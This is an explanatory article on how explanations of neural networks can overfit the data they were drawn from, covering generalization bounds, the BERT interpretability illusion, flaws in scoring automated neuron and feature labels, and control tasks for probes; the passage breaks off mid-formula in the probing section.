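# Overfitting in interpretability: when explanations of a neural network fit only the data they were drawn from

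## What does it mean for an explanation to overfit?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A researcher may describe in a few words what one unit of a network responds to, or identify the small part of the network that does a particular job. Nearly all such explanations come from watching the network run on a limited collection of inputs, so an explanation can match the network closely on those inputs and poorly on others. Statisticians call this overfitting. They mostly study it in predictive models, which can fit chance patterns in their data along with the real one, but an explanation of a model can overfit for the same reason.

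The problem matters most where safety depends on the explanation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, first appeared in 2024 and describes the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe once people use it. According to the paper, this requires the analysis to hold outside the data it came from.

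### Networks, data and kinds of explanation

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. A language model converts text to numbers, passes them through its layers, and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. The intermediate numbers it computes for an input are its activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and it fires on an input when its activation is high.

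Developers produce this arithmetic by starting from random settings and letting an automatic procedure adjust them so that the network makes fewer mistakes on a large body of examples, the training data. A network with enough adjustable settings can reduce its mistakes by memorizing the training data, so developers judge it on examples that the procedure did not use, the test data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* states the rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

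Interpretability researchers usually study a trained network whose parameters no longer change, and they fit an explanation of it to data. The inputs they use to find, fit or choose the explanation make up its extraction set, and inputs they use for none of these steps make up a held-out set. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) has a section heading on test sets that also applies here: "It's not about how you call it, it's about how you use it!" If a researcher looks at some prompts to decide between two candidate explanations, those prompts are part of the extraction set, even if they are in a folder labelled "test".

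Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two ways of working. Researchers can take a network apart and ask what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. The main products are these:

- A neuron description is a phrase such as "fires on the names of cities". Its author, a person or a language model, writes it after looking at inputs on which the neuron fires.
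- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations, for instance whether a word is a noun. A linear probe amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers have looked for such directions for truth and for deception.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a feature, and it often gets a verbal label.
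- A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, on the researcher's account, carries out a behaviour. The usual check is ablation: remove the information in everything outside the circuit, by setting those activations to zero, to an average or to their values on another input, and see whether the behaviour survives.
- A causal graph lays out the steps of a proposed algorithm and assigns each step to a part of the network.

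Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. Researchers miss overfitting when they validate a description on the same inputs they used to write it.

### An explanation as a fitted model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives one definition that covers all these products. An explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model used in place of the network to answer certain questions about it. A researcher chooses a distribution μ of questions, a class E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the error in an answer. For a linear probe, each question is whether a word is a noun, given its activations; E contains the linear classifiers, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a circuit, each question is what the full network outputs on a prompt; E contains the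 possible subsets of the network's connections, and D measures how far the circuit's output is from the network's.

Write a(q) for the true answer to a question q and e(q) for the answer that explanation e gives. The population risk of e is its average error over all the questions that μ could produce:

L(e) = average of D(a(q), e(q)) over q drawn from μ

No one can compute this, because no one can ask every question. What a researcher can compute is the empirical risk, the average over the n questions in the extraction set:

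Lₙ(e) = (1/n) × [D(a(q₁), e(q₁)) + … + D(a(qₙ), e(qₙ))]

The generalization gap is L(e) − Lₙ(e), the error on new inputs minus the error on the extraction set. An explanation overfits when this gap is large. A probe that is wrong 30% of the time on both sets is weak, but it has not overfitted.

The gap between an explanation's error on the sample and its error on new data comes from selection. If a researcher fixes an explanation before collecting any data, its observed error is right on average because, as Seldin points out, a new example could just as well have landed in the sample. This no longer holds once the researcher uses the sample to pick the explanation with the lowest error, because a different sample might have produced a different pick. Seldin illustrates this with a team that chooses an archer for a competition by giving each candidate a single trial shot. If enough poor archers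 try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and win the place.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neuron labelling as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training fixes a human concept and searches for a network that matches it, while labelling fixes a neuron and searches a list of concepts for the best match. The longer the list, the more likely it is that some concept will match the neuron well by chance.

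### A match found by luck

Suppose a researcher has 20 sentences, each labeled as positive in tone or not, and searches 1,000 neurons for one that fires on the positive sentences and stays silent on the others. Suppose also that the neurons fire at random, each with an independent 50% chance of firing on each sentence.

For any single neuron, the chance of agreeing with the labels on 17 or more of the 20 sentences is 1,351 in 1,048,576, or about 0.13%. Among 1,000 neurons, 1.3 do so on average, and the chance that at least one does is 72%. The researcher who finds one has a "positive tone neuron" with an error of at most 0.15 on the extraction set and 0.5 on new sentences, a gap of at least 0.35.

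No individual measurement was faulty. If the researcher had named one neuron in advance, 17 matches out of 20 would have been good evidence, since a random neuron does that well only about once in 776 tries. But the researcher searched 1,000 neurons, so finding one that matched this well by chance was unsurprising. More data would have helped: with 100 sentences, the expected number of random neurons that match 85 or more is below one in a billion. Retesting the neuron on 20 fresh sentences would also have helped, because a neuron that matched by luck has only the same 1-in-776 chance of matching 17 or more again.

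A richer class makes overfitting worse. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, then for any sample, some member fits it perfectly. That member can still only guess for students outside the sample, so if the sample covers at most half of the students, its expected error over all students is at least 25%.

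In a well-known neuroscience demonstration, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They tested each of the 8,064 voxels, or small cubes, in the scanned region for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold.

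In their later journal article on the experiment, Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had made no such correction. They distinguished the salmon's problem from the related "non-independence error", in which a researcher chooses voxels because they correlate strongly with a task, then reports that correlation from the same data. This favours voxels whose noise happened to strengthen the correlation, so the reported figure is too high. The non-independence error is more like an overfitted explanation than the salmon's problem is. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the region with one half of the data and measuring the effect in the other.

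*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights. The analogy is imperfect because a standard correction removed the apparent activity in the salmon's brain, but some results on random networks are too strong for that kind of correction to remove.

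### How far the error can rise

Statistical learning theory puts a limit on the gap when the class E is finite. Suppose that each answer has an error between 0 and 1 and that the n questions are independent draws from the same source as future questions. For one explanation, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its observed error falls short of its true error by t or more: that chance is at most e^(−2nt²). With |E| explanations in the class, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, |E| × e^(−2nt²). Set the sum equal to a small number δ, solve for t, and the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

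L(e) ≤ Lₙ(e) + √[(ln|E| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

for every explanation in the class at once. It therefore holds for the one that the researcher picked, whatever the method of picking. For a single explanation fixed beforehand, ln|E| is zero and drops out.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of the class size, which is why learning from data is possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets this logarithm as the length of the description needed to identify one member of the class. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) summarizes such bounds as √(complexity/n), with complexity measured differently in different settings.

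Circuits give a concrete example of the extra term in the bound. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often study. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges, or connections between components, in the model and reports a median size of 200 edges for circuits found on one standard task. There are about 10⁵²⁷ ways to choose 200 edges out of 32,491, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1,214. If a circuit scores 1 on each prompt where its answer differs from the full network's and 0 otherwise, the extra term at δ = 0.05 is as follows.

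| Explanation | Candidates | Inputs | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron picked from a list | 1,000 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Neuron picked from a list | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 200-edge circuit picked on its extraction set | about 10⁵²⁷ | 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 200-edge circuit picked on its extraction set | about 10⁵²⁷ | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| One fixed circuit on fresh prompts | 1 | 1,000 | 0.04 |

Even if a circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on all 1,000 prompts of its extraction set, this bound would still allow it to be wrong on 78% of new ones. The extraction set also provides too little information to single out one such circuit, which takes about 1,750 yes/no answers, because 1,000 prompts scored as match or mismatch supply at most 1,000. Reducing the bound's extra term to 0.05 would take about 243,000 prompts. For a circuit the researcher has already fixed, about 600 fresh prompts are enough.

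The figure of 0.78 is a worst case. Nobody has measured a gap of that size here, and the true gap may be tiny. The derivation counts every circuit as a separate chance for bad luck, although two circuits that share 199 edges will mostly succeed and fail together. Seldin makes the general point that the richness of a class matters more than the number of its members. Discovery algorithms also examine only a small fraction of the possible circuits. Still, the calculation shows that the number of candidates and a good score on the extraction set cannot together rule out severe overfitting. Testing on fresh prompts can rule it out, and such prompts are easy to produce.

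If an explanation makes no errors on its extraction set, the bound on its true error shrinks faster as the number of inputs n grows, because an explanation with true error ε makes no errors on n inputs with probability at most e^(−εn). *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a bound of (ln|E| + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root. For a circuit that makes no errors on 10,000 prompts, the bound is 0.12 instead of 0.25, but at 1,000 prompts it exceeds 1 and is useless.

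Seldin also shows how to tighten the bound for explanations that the researcher considers plausible in advance. The researcher divides the permitted failure probability δ unevenly among the explanations, giving the plausible ones larger shares. For an explanation with a share of one hundredth, ln 100 replaces ln|E| in the bound. If a circuit received that share because of earlier work, its extra term would be about 0.06 on 1,000 prompts. The researcher has to fix the shares before seeing the data, or the guarantee fails.

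The effective sample can also be smaller than the dataset. Yan and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for neuron labels under several similarity measures, some of which use only part of the data. Recall, the share of a concept's appearances on which the neuron fires, depends only on inputs where the concept is present. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a set of 10,000 images contains about ten useful ones, and the margin of error for a single label is 0.43. For accuracy the margin is 0.014, but accuracy is a poor guide here because a neuron that never fires would match such a concept on 99.9% of images.

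### Four ways to be wrong

Overfitting is one failure among several, and held-out data do not expose them all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four.

Estimation error is the part of an explanation's error that comes from using a finite sample and from the chance details and choices of one analysis, such as which inputs the researcher drew, which random seed they used, and how many comparisons they left uncorrected. Overfitting is a form of estimation error in which the explanation has low error on the extraction set and higher error on held-out inputs. More data reduces it.

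Misspecification means that the class E is too limited to contain a good explanation. If a network stores a property in a form that no linear classifier can decode, every linear probe for that property will do badly on both the inputs it was fitted to and new ones. The generalization gap is then close to zero, but the explanation is still bad. Collecting more inputs will not help. Widening the class may help, but it also increases ln|E|.

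Explanations are non-identifiable when several incompatible ones fit equally well, no matter how many questions of the same kind the researcher asks. For example, if a network has two redundant pathways for the same behaviour, a circuit containing either one alone will reproduce the output on both the extraction set and fresh prompts.

The last failure is to measure something other than what the claim is about. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call the quantity that would answer the question of interest the estimand, and give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept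 that affects both the activations and the refusal. If researchers change the activations and refusals change with them, they have shown an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they found the only mechanism or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the refusal).

Joshi and colleagues find the same mismatch in automatic neuron and feature descriptions. A description can predict very well when a feature fires on held-out text, and so pass a proper test for overfitting, even though its author has no evidence about how the feature affects the model's output. A held-out test checks only the quantity the researcher measured, so it cannot correct for choosing the wrong one.

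### New samples and new kinds of input

The bound assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the extraction set. Seldin warns that the results are invalid without this assumption, and gives the example of a language model that is trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy may drop sharply, even though both are in English. A change like this between the extraction set and the inputs an explanation is later applied to is called a distribution shift.

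Yan and colleagues mention a chest X-ray model in which a neuron supposedly represents lung opacity but in fact responds to markings specific to a hospital. Suppose that most of the patients with opaque lungs in the extraction set came from that hospital. The label "lung opacity" would then fit both the extraction set and a thousand fresh images from the same mix of hospitals, so it would pass an ordinary held-out test. But it would fail on images from a hospital that marks its films differently.

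The error in use therefore has three parts. Write L′(e) for the average error of an explanation on the inputs where people will rely on it. Then

L′(e) = Lₙ(e) + [L(e) − Lₙ(e)] + [L′(e) − L(e)]

The bound limits the middle term, which is the generalization gap for new samples of the same kind. It does not limit the last term, the effect of distribution shift, and a larger extraction set from the same source does not reduce that effect. We can learn about its size only from inputs of the new kind or from a good argument about why the mechanism should carry over.

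Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, warn that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers validate them only on the distribution that produced them. They recommend testing under a distribution shift that keeps the supposed mechanism intact and breaks the shortcuts that compete with it. For the X-ray neuron, the test images would show opaque lungs without the hospital's markings and healthy lungs with them. If the neuron responds to opacity, it should fire on the first group of images but not the second.

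An explanation can still hold when the data shifts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained its sparse autoencoder on activations from text alone and found that the features also responded sensibly to images. Some features responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete instances of it. For example, a feature for security vulnerabilities fired on prose about them and on actual insecure code. The paper offers this as a reason to hope that features learned from discussions of a danger would also respond to real cases of it, but it calls the observations "very preliminary" and cautions against inferring too much about safety from them.

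## Do descriptions of neurons and features hold beyond the examples they were written from?

Researchers usually label a neuron by running the network on a large collection of text, sorting the passages by how strongly the neuron fires on them, and reading the top few to find what they have in common. These passages are an unusual sample because they include only the neuron's strongest activations in one collection. Suppose a neuron fires on questions of every kind, but the collection comes from a cooking forum. The top passages will all be questions about food, so "questions about cooking" will look like a good label, even though the cooking theme comes from the forum.

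### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this happens in practice. BERT is a Google language model whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as a neuron. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels. They then picked neurons at random and, for each one, looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

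On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles. Its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. On the novels, its top sentences described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections could easily have chosen a label that the other two contradict.

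Most of the patterns were real. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that came from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. However, a neuron's pattern changed from one collection to another, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both annotators also saw patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

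Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each collection covers a narrow range of English, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from BERT's activations. Second, within that range, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to lie close together and share a topic. Third, the annotators differed in how many patterns they found, with one finding about one for every two sets and another finding more than one per set.

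Some meanings did carry over across collections. The team divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from group to group. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% of pairs showed it, which is far more than expected by chance but a small fraction of the rate in any single collection.

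The song-title label would probably have held for new Quora questions, so its failure is mainly due to distribution shift. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that two precautions may avoid the illusion. They study neurons that make a model more likely to predict one particular word, and they expect these neurons to behave consistently across contexts. They also take their prompts from the Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text. Their labels describe attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-4 wrote each label from 20 prompts, then used it to classify 10 new ones from a separate part of the Pile. Some labels did well, but the average score for the model GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for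 guessing. Neo and colleagues add that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text, and that they did not study weaker activations.

### Scoring a label by simulation

Reading top passages by hand is too slow to cover every neuron in a large model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the work by having GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most, because this worked better than showing it random ones.

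They then tested each label by simulation. GPT-4 receives the label and some text, but not the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token (a word or piece of a word) from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

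Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random passages might contain no activations to predict. The scoring set for each neuron therefore combined five passages with top activations and five random ones. This made the test practical, but half of the passages were the same kind that had been used to write the label.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a score can miss large errors in a label. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but this error can affect the score only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in 10,000 mentions it, the chance that any of the five will is about 1 in 2,000.

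They then tested 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of neurons reached. For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it, placed these in sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected sentences that did make the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered them. The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that their labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the inputs that made the neurons fire (recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

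Labels from randomly chosen neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. But within this group, GPT-4's labels with higher simulation scores did not have better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1). All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a trend is hard to detect in such a narrow range, but within that range a higher score was no reason to trust one label over another.

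### Detection and fuzzing

Later methods put more weight on passages where a unit does not activate. The research group EleutherAI describes a sparse autoencoder feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad and has low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow and has low recall. Simulation scores favour recall, so the broad label can score well despite its low precision.

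Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with yes-or-no tasks that take less compute. They recorded the activations of sparse autoencoder features over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B forty passages that activated the feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short label. They then gave a scoring model the label and different passages. In the detection task, the scoring model judged whether the feature fired anywhere in a passage. In the fuzzing task, some tokens were marked and it judged whether they fit the label.

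The lower cost allowed a larger and more varied scoring set of 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 on which it does not. The 100 on which it fires included ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths. On this set, labels based only on the strongest activations usually ruled out passages where the feature does not fire, but missed many where it fires weakly. For one feature, the label based on the top passages described buffers, things that separate or protect. The label based on passages from the whole range also covered "buffs" and the television show *Buffy*, and it raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93, a difference that scoring on top passages alone would have hidden.

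Wider sampling produced better labels on average, but it sometimes obscured a clear pattern. For a feature about food, the wide sample led to a vague label about prepositions and possession, whose detection accuracy was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The label written from the top passages scored 0.89.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of score, because each misses some problems. One feature's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. The scoring model could recognize a marked "is" as such a verb, but could not tell from the label which passages would activate the feature.

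These tests use different passages for scoring and labelling, but take both from the same body of text, so they would not detect an illusion like BERT's. The separation was also incomplete in delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that delphi draws the labelling and test passages with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's "random" choices. As a result, the model that wrote each feature's label had already received 10 of the 50 test passages. This overlap could inflate scores only to a limited extent. If the scoring model were right on all ten repeated passages and on 70% of the other forty, its overall accuracy would be 76% instead of 70%.

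### High scores without reading the label

Chen's main finding, which is more serious, is that simple rules can get high scores on standard test sets without using the labels. Neuronpedia, a public website about sparse autoencoder features, stores past fuzzing tests and the answers language models gave. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small, which had 1,001 test runs. A run normally has 20 passages where the feature fires and 5 where it doesn't.

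Because of this imbalance, Chen uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of firing passages that get a "yes" and the share of silent passages that get a "no". Always answering "yes" scores 0.5. The language models averaged 0.838.

The software behind these tests crops and marks the passages in ways that reveal the answers. It crops each firing passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the middle token is almost always marked. In firing passages, it marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, 1.9 tokens on average. In silent passages, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in the average firing passage, rounded up, which averages 3.6. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Answering "yes" unless the number of marks matches the number used for silent passages gives 0.969.

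The counting rule works only if the count for silent passages is known in advance. Chen therefore also tried rules that don't need this count. One of them, answering "yes" if the marks form a single unbroken run, scored 0.924. Chen found this rule after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 held-out features, where it scored 0.913 and the language models scored 0.844.

There is a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Write TV for the total variation distance between the marks on firing passages and the marks on silent ones, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The balanced accuracy of a rule that uses only the marks is then at most

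½ × (1 + TV)

If the software marked both kinds of passage in the same way, every such rule would score exactly 0.5.

OpenAI's simulation data have a similar weakness, since the file for each neuron lists its five top passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every other token gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4, which did not see the order, scored 0.160 with its own labels. The rule succeeds without locating a single active token, because a correlation over all tokens has two parts:

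r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, r_b is the correlation between passage averages, and η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between passages. η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A rule that predicts a single value for each passage has no variation within passages, so it can score at most η. On OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

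Chen proposes a standard for when a score is evidence about a label. The researcher lists in advance some rules that ignore the label and the words and use only how the test was built (positions, marks, the passage a token belongs to). The score counts only if it is higher than every listed rule's score on the same test items. It must also fall to the best rule's score or below when the scoring model receives labels shuffled across features.

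To see whether a scoring model could meet this standard, Chen built a test without the position clue. The test covered 49 features and used 64-token windows of ordinary web text. About half of the windows contained an activation at a random position, and the rest were chosen at random. The main scoring model was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The correlations were as follows.

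| Test and scoring model | True label | Shuffled label | Best explanation-free rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data, Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |
| Natural windows, Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Natural windows, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

Jev meets the standard on the natural windows. The within-passage part contributes 0.285 of its 0.331 score, so most of its success came from finding the right tokens. Llama's result is less secure. It beats the best position rule shared by all features, but it does not clearly beat the 0.171 scored by a rule that uses the real activations to choose the best position for each feature.

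The first row of the table shows that a score can fall short of the standard even when the scoring model uses the label well. Jev's score on OpenAI's data fell almost to zero when the labels were shuffled, but a rule based on file order still scored higher than Jev. Chen therefore also checked whether the language models in Neuronpedia's tests had relied on the clues. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted firing passages about 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, while Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear difference. When Chen ran Llama again on the 500 features, with silent passages marked in the same way as firing ones, its average score changed by only 0.001. This is good evidence that Llama's high scores did not come from a shortcut, although a shortcut could have produced them.

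A model trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model on stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on 100 held-out features. The same kind of model trained without any labels reached 0.438. On the natural windows, the first model's correlation fell to 0.193, so its good result on held-out features had depended heavily on how the passages were cropped.

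Chen did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's passages (0.478) than on natural windows (0.331), but the features ranked in a similar order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Llama's fuzzing scores with the original marks and with matched marks had a rank correlation of 0.95. But the comparison of Jev's rankings was small, and its power to detect a real reordering is unknown.

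Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that the choice of text and the draw of examples affect scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder does, and also change which features rank highest.

### Does the label describe what the unit does?

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test when a unit fires, not how it affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects on output in GPT-2 XL by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs the same prompt again, but gives one neuron the activation it has when the year in the prompt is 2000. If that neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

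They ran tests of this kind on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, using groups of neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept. On most tasks, except those involving numbers, swapping these neurons had about the same effect as swapping randomly chosen ones. Swapping neurons that the team chose because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. So there were neurons with a causal role, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones they were. Part of the problem may be that the labels describe single neurons, since the team found no task on which swapping just one neuron changed the model's behaviour.

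Paulo and colleagues later added a score for a feature's effects on the model's output. They change the feature's activation while the model generates text, then measure how much more probability a scoring model assigns to the label after reading that text than after reading text generated without the change. They compare changes of equal strength, because a strong enough change would force the same output every time and make any feature easy to describe. One feature had a detection score of only 0.6, but activating it made the model produce words associated with reputation. Across the features tested, those with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher effect scores on average, so a feature that is hard to label from its inputs may still have an effect that is easy to describe.

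## Does an accurate probe show what the model represents or what the probe has learned?

A neuron description covers one unit, but a network may spread a property over thousands of units. A probe tests for the property using all of a layer's activations at once. For example, to find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher records the layer's activations at each word and trains the probe to predict the word's tag from them, without changing the language model. The researcher then takes the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences as a measure of how well the layer encodes parts of speech.

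Testing a probe on held-out sentences shows whether it has memorized its training sentences, but not whether it has memorized the vocabulary, because most words in the new sentences also occur in the old ones. If the activations reveal the current input word, the probe can learn word by word that "the" is a determiner and "walked" is a verb, and it will label them correctly in new sentences too. Its generalization gap will be small, even though the network may represent only the word's identity.

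A probe can tag most words correctly from their identity alone. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model whose lowest layer represents each word without context. A probe on that layer tagged 93.7% of words correctly, compared with 97.5% for a probe on the next layer, which uses context.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe could do by memorizing words. It has four steps:

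1. Give every distinct word, or word type, a random tag. Draw the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that common tags stay common.
2. Replace the real tags with these random ones in both the training and the test sentences. If "dog" drew "preposition", it is a preposition everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and measure its accuracy on the held-out sentences.
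4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict the random tags. The probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag separately, and it can only guess the tags of words that never appeared in training.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags. A linear probe for this task has about 46,000 weights. A multilayer probe, which puts a hidden layer of 1,000 units between the activations and the prediction, has more than a million.

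| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The large multilayer probe did nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, so memorization could explain almost all of its accuracy. The linear probe was just as accurate on the real tags and much worse at memorizing, though it still got 71% of the random tags right.

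The table also includes Hewitt and Liang's tests of regularization, which restricts a model to keep it from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout, the most popular method for probes at the time, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It did not make the multilayer probes more selective at part-of-speech tagging. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights also helped at some settings. Researchers normally choose regularization to shrink the generalization gap, but a probe that memorizes words already has a small gap, so a method can achieve a small gap and still leave the memorization in place.

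Choosing the most selective probe lowers accuracy on harder tasks. In the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, and a multilayer probe reached 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. After Hewitt and Liang tuned both kinds of probe for selectivity, the best multilayer probe was still more accurate, at 92.8% against 91.0%. They concluded that ELMo holds some information about syntax that the simplest probe cannot extract.

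ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Earlier studies had found higher part-of-speech accuracy on the first contextual layer than on the second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first and 96.6% on the second. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use that to guess the tag.

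Hewitt and Liang found a larger reversal with an untrained network that they placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. A multilayer probe reached 97.1% accuracy on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so training seemed to have contributed nothing. The probe's selectivity, however, was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer. These figures show that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang offer it only as a hypothesis that the probes on the other layers relied on word identity, because the figures do not establish this.

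### Is memorization a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

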